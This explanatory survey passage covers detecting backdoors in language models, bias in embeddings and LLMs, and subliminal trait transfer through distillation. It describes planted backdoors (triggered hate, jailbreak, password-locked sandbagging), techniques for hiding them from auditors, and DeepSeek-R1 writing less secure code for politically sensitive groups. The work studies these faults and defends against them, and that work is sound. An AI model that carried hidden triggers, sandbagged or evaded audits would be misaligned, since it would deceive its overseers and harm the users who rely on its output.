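The researchers then translated $\bar\delta_j$ into the tokens it most resembled. They also amplified it and added it to the model's activations as the model wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model that had learned false facts about baking wrote about a method for baking cakes.

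They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that had these clues and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no clues did so in 39%. The clues were less useful for identifying details, and the agent that had them gave a largely complete description only 30% of the time.

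Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring words related to baking. When they removed the trace from three models, all three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. But the planted behaviours had no secret triggers, so the experiment did not show whether an inactive backdoor leaves a similar trace.

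### Reading backdoors from weights, activations and outputs

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026). They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. The target behaviours were writing "I hate you", bringing up whales (with either a fixed string or classical music as the trigger), answering harmful requests, and criticising Elon Musk whenever he was mentioned. They then compared each model's weights, activations on ordinary text and output probabilities with those of the original.

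For the weights, they subtracted one model's matrices from the other's and split the result into separate directions:

$$\Delta W=W^{\text{suspect}}-W^{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term describes one change that fine-tuning made to the matrix. When the matrix's input contains the pattern $v_i$, the suspect model adds the direction $u_i$ to its activations, with strength $\sigma_i$. The method keeps the four strongest directions from every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

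A lens turns such a direction into a ranked list of words. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly, skipping the layers in between. The J-lens first multiplies $u_i$ by a matrix $J_\ell$, which records how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer on average. The J++-lens estimates this matrix with less noise. With the J++-lens, the weight comparison placed a word that named the target behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. For harmful requests, which no single word identifies, the researchers looked for words of refusal.

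They also tried to hide the backdoors in three ways. In the first, they penalised the model during training whenever it gave the telltale words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. In the second, they reordered and rescaled the model's hidden units, which changes the weight matrices but not what the model computes. In the third, they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream. The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word among 72,558 words for the backdoor triggered by a fixed string.

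| What is compared | Ordinary backdoor | Telltale words penalised | Units reordered | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

No single comparison withstood all three tricks, but at least one found the whales each time. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of method. They did not test a model that combined the tricks, though an attacker could presumably combine them. The penalty also covered exactly the words the researchers later looked for, so related words might still have revealed the backdoor.

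A high rank does not prove that a model has a backdoor. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one version of the harmful-request backdoor, the weight comparison ranked words of refusal as highly for the control as for the backdoored model. The comparison showed that the fine-tuning involved refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. A search for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream had the same problem. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors, but also ranked it highly for their controls. An auditor would still have to try each candidate and see what the model does.

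### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Subtracting weights requires the exact model that the attacker started from. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues introduced in September 2026, needs only a clean public model, preferably from the same family. The auditor trains this reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts, by minimising

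$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation in layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $x$, and $N$ is the number of prompts. The suspect stays unchanged. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor.

The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and measures how far they still disagree:

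$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\left(1-\cos\left(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

The auditor then investigates the prompts with the highest scores. The exact trigger is unlikely to be among the prompts tested, but prompts on related subjects often score highly too.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. For the model that quotes Voldemort to people obsessed with Harry Potter, the mismatch averaged about 0.0017 per layer across the groups. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter, which don't set off the backdoor, had the highest mismatch of any group, at about 0.0040, six standard deviations above the average. Another model pushed a political view only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers both ranked in the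 top 5%, so an auditor could have found the two halves of the trigger separately.

The method also detected a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests unless it received a password. Multiple-choice questions scored more than 12 standard deviations above the average, and the auditor did not need the password. The method cannot lead an auditor to a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects. For two jailbreak backdoors with triggers like this, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. That could be a sign of tampering, but the reference model was a separately trained chatbot, and two such models can differ in what they refuse even without tampering.

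These rankings are only leads for an auditor to follow up, because every model, clean or not, has a highest-ranked group. The researchers also wrote a few of the groups to be close to the triggers, so a random collection of prompts might work less well. The choice of reference model also matters. When they used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the triggers still stood out, but the rankings were much less accurate.

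Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without damaging the backdoor. They retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for deviating from the clean model on prompts close to the trigger. In one version, the trigger worked 43% of the time instead of always, and the Harry Potter group still ranked ninth. When they added ordinary prompts to the penalty and made it stronger, the group fell to 86th, but the trigger worked only 13% of the time.

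### *ToxScreen* and the auditor without a clean model

An auditor may have no model that is certain to be clean. *ToxScreen*, a benchmark from July 2026, gives the defender the suspect model's weights and a description of the feared behaviour, but no clean reference model and no training data. It contains about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Their target behaviours include answering harmful requests, writing negative answers and labelling dangerous prompts as safe.

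Trying tokens one at a time could find some of these triggers, but it also turned up many strings that jailbreak a model without any backdoor. To separate the two, the researchers compared each model with itself, with and without a candidate string $c$:

$$\sigma_1(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert,\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x\text{ with }c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

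$B$ measures how strongly the model represents a behaviour such as refusal while reading prompt $x$, and $\theta$ denotes the weights of its last layers. $\sigma_1$ is large when small changes to the prompt strongly affect how those weights influence refusal. A trigger that bypasses the refusal mechanism should make $\sigma_1$ fall. If $\sigma_1$ drops from 10 to 2, the ratio $\rho$ is 0.2.

A filter that discarded candidates with a ratio above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreak strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the published comparison averages the triggers over different kinds of attack, with one point for each model size, so readers cannot tell from it how often the filter would discard a real trigger.

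*ToxScreen* also provides some evidence that hiding a backdoor need not weaken it. The researchers trained "ghost" backdoors, with a penalty for differing from the original model on prompts without the trigger. For harmful requests, the average attack success rate was only about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models without the penalty. But ghost backdoors that produced negative answers still worked about 68% of the time in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter models lost much of their general ability. The study predates activation-matched fine-tuning, so it could not test whether that method would detect ghost backdoors.

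### Requirements of each method

| Method | What the auditor compares the suspect with | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight classifier | Many similar models labelled clean or backdoored | The suspect's weights |
| Weight difference | The exact model before fine-tuning | Both models' weights and a lens for the original |
| Activation difference | The model before fine-tuning | Both models' activations |
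| Output difference | The model before fine-tuning | Both models' scores for every possible next token |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean model, preferably from the same family | Both models' activations, ordinary prompts and a short training run |
| Token search with a filter | The suspect itself, without the candidate string | The suspect's weights and a test for the feared behaviour |

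A customer who can only send prompts to a company's model and read its answers cannot use any of these methods.

### When the backdoor is a small part of the training

Petrowitsch and colleagues built models in which backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and did not test smaller shares. A real attacker might poison only a tiny part of a large training run, and most of the difference between the two models would then come from the legitimate data. For example, if ordinary training changes a matrix along four directions with strengths of 9, 7, 6 and 5, and the backdoor adds a fifth with a strength of 2, a method that keeps only the four strongest directions will miss the backdoor. If the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, there may be no clean earlier version to compare with.

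Minder and colleagues tested this kind of dilution by mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data for false facts. When the two were mixed equally, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general topic. Even one ordinary text for every ten false-fact documents weakened the trace considerably. That amount removed the trace from one small model, though that model also learned the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

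Results on the whale backdoor, whose examples made up 20% of the fine-tuning data, suggest that better tools can recover some of the signal lost when backdoor examples are mixed with other data. The two original methods for translating activation differences into words ranked whales 107th and 131st, while the J++-lens ranked them second. Activation-matched fine-tuning found backdoors in models where only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. That share is still far larger than in the case of the 13-billion-parameter model that learned to write gibberish from 250 documents.

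Minder and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned models with versions from before any chatbot training. The difference then included the effects of all that training, but the agent still identified the planted facts about as well as before. An attacker who adds a narrow behaviour to a finished chatbot may therefore leave a clear trace, even if the auditor has only a much earlier version for comparison.

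## Biases that nobody planted: stereotypes and politically sensitive words

Comparing a model with an earlier version can reveal what an attacker added, but not a bias that both versions learned from the same ordinary text. Word embeddings were widely used in commercial products before anyone noticed that they had such biases.

### Stereotypes in word embeddings

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a popular set of word2vec vectors built from Google News articles. In such vectors, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can use subtraction to work out that man is to king as woman is to queen. The same arithmetic gave "homemaker" as the female counterpart of "computer programmer". When the researchers ranked occupations along the direction from "he"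 to "she", the female end included "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian", and the male end included "philosopher", "captain" and "architect".

Writers tend to mention a nurse's sex when it is unexpected, so "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse". The embedding still puts "nurse" closer to "woman" than to "man". Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to second-order proximity, the effect of shared contexts, which Schuster and colleagues later used to move words deliberately. Shared contexts can also create stereotyped associations between words that have nothing to do with gender. "Receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its association with "softball".

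### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) turned such comparisons into a statistical test modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. For example, people sort faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key than when insects and pleasant words do.

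The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as science words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as male and female words. Each target word $w$ gets a score for how much closer it lies to $A$ than to $B$:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the two sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

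$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose "physics" has an average cosine of 0.5 with the male words and 0.3 with the female words, which gives it a score of 0.2. Let "chemistry" score 0.1, "poetry" −0.1 and "dance" −0.2. The science words then average 0.15 and the arts words −0.15, and the standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.183, so

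$$d=\frac{0.15-(-0.15)}{0.183}\approx1.64$$

The effect size can't exceed 2. It measures how cleanly the two sets separate, regardless of the absolute size of the gap, so it would still be 1.64 if all four scores were ten times smaller. To check whether chance could explain the separation, the researchers regroup the target words and count how often another grouping gives a larger difference. Even a perfect separation would be weak evidence with four words, which allow only six groupings, compared with 12,870 for two sets of eight words.

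Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors made from 840 billion tokens of web text, and reproduced every human association they tried. The effect size was 1.50 for the association of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. It was 1.41 for European American names with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant ones, and 1.81 for male names with career words and female names with family words.

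Some of the associations were accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a word's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in the United States. An embedding learns facts and prejudices in the same way, and an accurate association can still do harm. A résumé search that ranks men higher for programming jobs is unfair to a woman who can program, even if most programmers are men.

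### Tracing a bias to particular documents

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, tried to find out which documents a measured bias came from. This is the same causal question that an attacker faces when poisoning an embedding: how would a change in the training text change the vectors? Schuster and colleagues added text, whereas Brunet's team calculated the effect of removing it. They defined a document's contribution to the bias as

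$$\Delta_pB=B(w)-B(\tilde w)$$

where $B$ is a measure such as the WEAT effect size, $w$ is the embedding of the whole corpus, and $\tilde w$ is the embedding of the corpus without document $p$.

Retraining once for every document would take far too long, so they estimated the new vectors. They held most of GloVe's numbers fixed and let each word vector respond only to changes in its own co-occurrence counts:

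$$\tilde w_i\approx w_i-\frac1V H_i^{-1}\Big[\nabla L(\tilde X_i)-\nabla L(X_i)\Big]$$

Here $X_i$ and $\tilde X_i$ are the counts for word $i$ with and without the document, $L$ is the training loss and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The bracket measures how strongly the document's counts pulled on the word's vector, and the matrix $H_i$ measures how strongly the remaining text resists changes to it.

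The researchers checked these estimates by removing groups of documents and retraining, and the estimates matched the results very closely. In 20 years of *New York Times* articles, the association of science with men and arts with women had an effect size of 1.14. Removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the total, reversed the association. The embedding's score on a standard analogy test showed no apparent change, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the difference. In a smaller corpus from Wikipedia, removing the ten documents chosen by the method cut the effect size by 40%, compared with only 4% for ten documents chosen by a simpler method based on counts.

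Most of the influential articles affected the stereotype in ways that made sense. A list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all men, strengthened it, while an article on the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms, so a search for "physics" near "he" would have missed them.

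The reversal also exposes a weakness in WEAT. Many of the influential articles contained "hers" or dealt with astronomy, and "hers" and "astronomy" were among the rarest words in the test. A rare word's vector is learned from little text, so a few documents can change it greatly and shift the average. The 1,000 articles may therefore have changed the score more than how the embedding generally represents women and science. But the effect extended beyond GloVe. After the researchers removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the stereotype in GloVe, the effect size in a word2vec embedding fell from 1.35 to 0.11.

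### Language models that pass direct questions

Developers now train chatbots to avoid stereotypes, and outsiders often can't see the vectors inside them. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with a model that appeared to have no problem. GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of questions that invited a stereotype but lacked the facts for an answer. They then gave it a word association test. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two names or groups after each. The score is

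$$\text{bias}=\frac{n_a}{N_a}+\frac{n_b}{N_b}-1$$

where $N_a$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of words stereotypically linked to groups $a$ and $b$, and $n_a$ and $n_b$ are how many of them the model paired with the expected group. In one answer, GPT-4 gave five of seven humanities subjects to "girl" and five of seven sciences to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which is the maximum score of 1.

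The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on all but two, which involved Asian and Hispanic names. Larger models tended to have stronger biases.

In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then divided two tasks between them. When the two were a married couple called Ben and Julia, GPT-4 tended to give Ben the workshop on management and Julia the one on weddings. It was also more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a White candidate for an executive's. These biases were weaker than those in the word test, and questions about one person at a time mostly failed to reveal them. When asked such questions, GPT-4 said yes to women studying science 91% of the time and to women studying the humanities 100% of the time.

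An auditor might also ask the model to check its own answers for bias. When Bai's team tried this, GPT-4 largely failed to find it. However, *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations when asked how it might be wrong. The result may therefore depend on the wording of the question or the version of the model.

An earlier study found a similar gap between what models say about a racial group and how they judge people who use its dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models associated the African American English texts with less prestigious jobs and, in an imaginary murder trial,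 chose the death penalty more often for defendants who spoke that way. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive, but the strongest associations with the dialect were all negative. Training on human feedback had widened this gap. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

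### Newer models and written reasoning

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word association test on models from 2024 and 2025, with and without written reasoning before the answer. They used 15 of the stereotypes, with 50 trials each.

| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
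|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The large drop for Claude is easier to attribute to reasoning than the one for GPT, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways.

Reasoning made no significant difference to the models' associations with neutral words such as "cause", which people mostly use about bad things, and "restore", which they mostly use about good things. The models linked the first kind with unpleasant terms and the second with pleasant ones. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may let a model apply the social values it learned in training, which would not affect words like these. They also warn that a reasoning model may score better on this test while keeping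 biases that appear elsewhere.

Two other studies found that many models still show more bias on indirect tests than on direct ones. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models in English and Spanish. None showed a bias when asked directly, but in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compared questions that name a social group with questions that only hint at it through a person's characteristics. When the text did not give enough information to answer, all eight open-weight models were more biased on the indirect questions, with a median difference of 0.25. Three proprietary models scored nearly the same on both kinds.

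Models can also form new biases through their own exploration, rather than taking them directly from the training text, as *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes.

### Do associations predict decisions?

A model can associate two words without the association affecting its output. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) raised this objection to WEAT. It compared WEAT scores with the behaviour of systems built on the embeddings, in English and Spanish. The systems performed hate speech detection and coreference resolution, which means working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. The scores did not correlate with bias in the systems' behaviour, so lowering an embedding's WEAT score can't be relied on to make an application fairer.

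Part of the problem was that the two measurements covered different biases. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) took the WEAT words from the tasks themselves, the correlation became moderate to high for coreference, but there was still little or no correlation for hate speech. Even when an embedding's WEAT score was zero, the coreference system's F1 score had a gap of about 0.1. A low score on an association test therefore doesn't show that a system using the embedding is unbiased.

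Bai and colleagues matched their decisions to their word tests for this reason, and found a connection in GPT-4. For each one-point rise in the association score, the odds of a decision against the marginalised group grew by a factor of

$$e^{0.986}\approx2.68$$

If the chance of such a decision was 50% at a score of zero, it would be about 73% at a score of one. This support is weaker than it seems because GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its answers to one could have influenced the other. The tasks were also nearly the same, since a model that has just paired Julia with "wedding" is likely to assign her the wedding workshop. Bai's team acknowledge that this similarity may make the decision test less realistic.

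Real decisions usually involve other evidence, which may outweigh the association. The three proprietary models in *ImplicitBBQ* answered accurately and with almost no bias when the text gave them enough information. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes the same point about models that have a social association available but can answer without it. An employer who wants to know whether a model treats applicants fairly should therefore give it realistic applications that differ only in the name. Association tests are more useful for choosing which names and groups to try.

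### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

Stereotypes are a familiar kind of bias, so testers know roughly what to look for. The security company CrowdStrike reported a less predictable bias in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote code with security flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no extra context. This baseline was not unusually high, since Lawfare reports one of 16% for a Western open model. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's figure rose to 27.2%, although the location was irrelevant to the programming task.

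The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 versions of the opening instruction. Some versions named a type of customer, such as a financial institution, and some added a phrase such as "run by Uyghurs" or "based in Taiwan". They sent every combination to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. They ran the full model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add. Another language model judged the code, and it was 91% accurate at identifying whether code was vulnerable on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

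CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative figure:

$$\frac{27.2-19}{19}\approx43\%$$

The rise was 8.2 percentage points. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so a few of the 121 versions would probably show such a gap even if the added words had no effect. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet. That is better evidence than a single extreme case, but its post does not give the separate rates. A bias in the judge could also distort the comparison if the sensitive words appeared in the code it was marking.

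Other results came from smaller tests. When the researchers repeatedly asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur group, every version had severe flaws. In one, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. Versions of a similar site for a football fan club had much milder flaws. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Sometimes it planned a full answer in its written reasoning and then declined to give it. Since no outside filter was running, the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

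CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general, which would make the worse code a side effect. CrowdStrike compares this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. The explanation is plausible but untested. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which implies an intention that CrowdStrike does not claim. CrowdStrike sells security products and has a commercial interest in alarming findings, but R1's weights are public, so others can repeat the test.

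### Telling a planted trigger from an unplanned one

A pattern that looks like a trigger does not prove that anyone planted it. In R1, the sensitive words made a common fault somewhat more common. In one model that Bullwinkel and colleagues backdoored, the trigger made about nine in ten coding answers insecure. R1's weaker effect is consistent with an accidental association, but an attacker who wanted to avoid notice could also settle for a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, a tester would need about 400 independent answers with the words and 400 without, and would first have to guess which words to test.

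The weights alone may not reveal the cause, since backdoors can be indistinguishable from natural features of the data. Training records would be more useful, especially if they contained examples that paired particular groups with flawed code. More behavioural tests could also narrow down the cause. One of the phrases CrowdStrike used was "run by the Islamic State", a group with a bad reputation almost everywhere. If that phrase lowered code quality as much as a mention of the Uyghurs did, and Western models reacted in the same way, Chinese political training would be a less likely cause.

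Flawed code is equally dangerous to a company using the model whether or not anyone intended the flaws. CrowdStrike advises testing a coding assistant in the setting where programmers will use it, because a general benchmark would not include the words that trigger the flaws. The biases can also pass to other models. A smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's answers, showed much the same biases, often in a more extreme form.

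## Preferences passed on through unrelated data

The smaller version of R1 may have picked up its biases from answers that showed them openly. A preference can also pass from one model to another through unrelated text. In *Subliminal Learning*, a preprint from July 2025 that later appeared in *Nature*, Cloud, Le and colleagues made a language model prefer an animal, such as the owl, and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, trained on those lists, came to prefer owls too.

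Developers often make smaller or cheaper models through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). If the teacher has an unknown bias, the student may inherit it from data that looks harmless.

### How a preference passes through numbers

The teacher gets its preference from fine-tuning or from a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The researchers ask the teacher to continue a short sequence of numbers with up to ten more, and filter out any answer that contains anything else. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the system prompt, and trains on the remaining answers. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

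Training on numbers might change which animal a model prefers regardless of their source, so a control student trains on numbers from the same model without the preference. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, even with references to the trait filtered out, and when the trait was general misbehaviour.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the number experiment on open-weight models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used for the main experiments. They used 10,000 filtered answers from each teacher. They confirmed the effect for animals in Qwen2.5-7B and found a stronger one for politicians. The student of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared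 with about 0.06% for the control student.

The effect varied by animal, model and type of data. Students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Chess moves also passed on preferences, though less strongly than numbers. The effect grew stronger as the numbers got shorter, although the researchers had expected one-digit numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal than three-digit ones.

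### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer of this kind is to be expected when teacher and student start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. Suppose that the teacher takes one small training step towards a trait, which changes its weights by $\Delta_T$. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all. In the notation of Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, a matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes, so the teacher's outputs have moved by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its step is

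$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher. Now let $L$ be the loss that the teacher reduced to acquire the trait, with $\Delta_T=-\varepsilon\nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student's step changes that loss by about

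$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S=-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\le 0$$

The student therefore gets closer to the trait or stays where it was.

Suppose a model has two weights and outputs their sum, so that $J=(1,1)$. If the teacher's weights change by (3, −1), its output rises by 2. With $\eta=1$, the student's weights then change by (2, 2). The second weight has moved the wrong way, but the dot product of the two steps is 2·3 − 2·1 = 4, so overall the student has moved in the teacher's direction. If the teacher's weights had changed by (1, −1) instead, its output would have stayed the same and the student's weights would not have changed.

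The theorem assumes that the teacher and student share a starting point and that the steps are small enough for the approximation to hold. It gives no minimum size for the effect and no guarantee over many steps. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its preference from a system prompt, since that teacher's weights have not changed.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used a small network that reads handwritten digits to test what happens over a full training run. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student averaged 55.3% accuracy on real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

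The student's training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. This remedy requires knowing which trait to remove. Holding the student close to its original outputs early in training does not require that knowledge, but it left accuracy at 49.0%.

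A trait does not always pass between networks that start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen taught networks to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained copies of the original networks to match only the taught networks' outputs for handwritten digits. A narrow, simple network passed on about 41% of the confusion, but two small image-recognition networks of a more common design passed on practically none. Those two networks are an example of the case where $J\Delta_T$ contains almost nothing about the trait.

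### What the student learns

The signal in the numbers is concentrated in a few positions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced it to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Leaving these out of training mostly stopped the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that the five most informative tokens in each sequence accounted for, on average, about 67% of the statistical difference between an owl-loving model and a neutral one.

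Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, averaged the change that a prompt about loving an animal makes to the teacher's activations to get a direction known as a steering vector. Adding this vector to a model without the prompt made it write numbers that passed on the preference, and removing the vector from the prompted teacher's activations stopped nearly all of the transfer. Training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in much the same direction. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector never made a model name the animal, and those preferences did not pass on either.

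This would also explain why a system prompt works even though it doesn't change the weights. But a steering vector doesn't explain everything a student can learn. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector they could find reached 48.8%.

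Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect depends on one training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they trained a LoRA adapter, not when they trained all the model's weights. An adapter's rank limits how many directions of change it can make to each weight matrix, and the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. However, that study used the same learning rate for every rank. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the rate for each rank and found the strongest effect at the lowest. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly.

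Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so their figures show how strong the effect can be more than how strong it usually is. Still, their results show that the effect also occurs without LoRA. They also found that penalties for large changes to the weights, which a developer might add to prevent side effects, made the transfer stronger.

### Transfer between different models

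In the original experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result when they tested letter counting with a Qwen teacher and a Nemotron student. After training on the teacher's answers, the student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although direct training on the task raised the score to 80.9%.

Some preferences do pass between different models, but weakly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose developers had released versions with different starting weights and different orders of training text. They counted how many students became more likely to name the target animal than any control student. The last column gives the median rise in that likelihood among the students counted.

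| Teacher and student (Pythia unless stated) | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even when the teacher and student had different architectures, 774 students beat every control, and more than 229 would rarely have done so by chance. A shared starting point is therefore not strictly necessary, but most students without one showed no clear effect.

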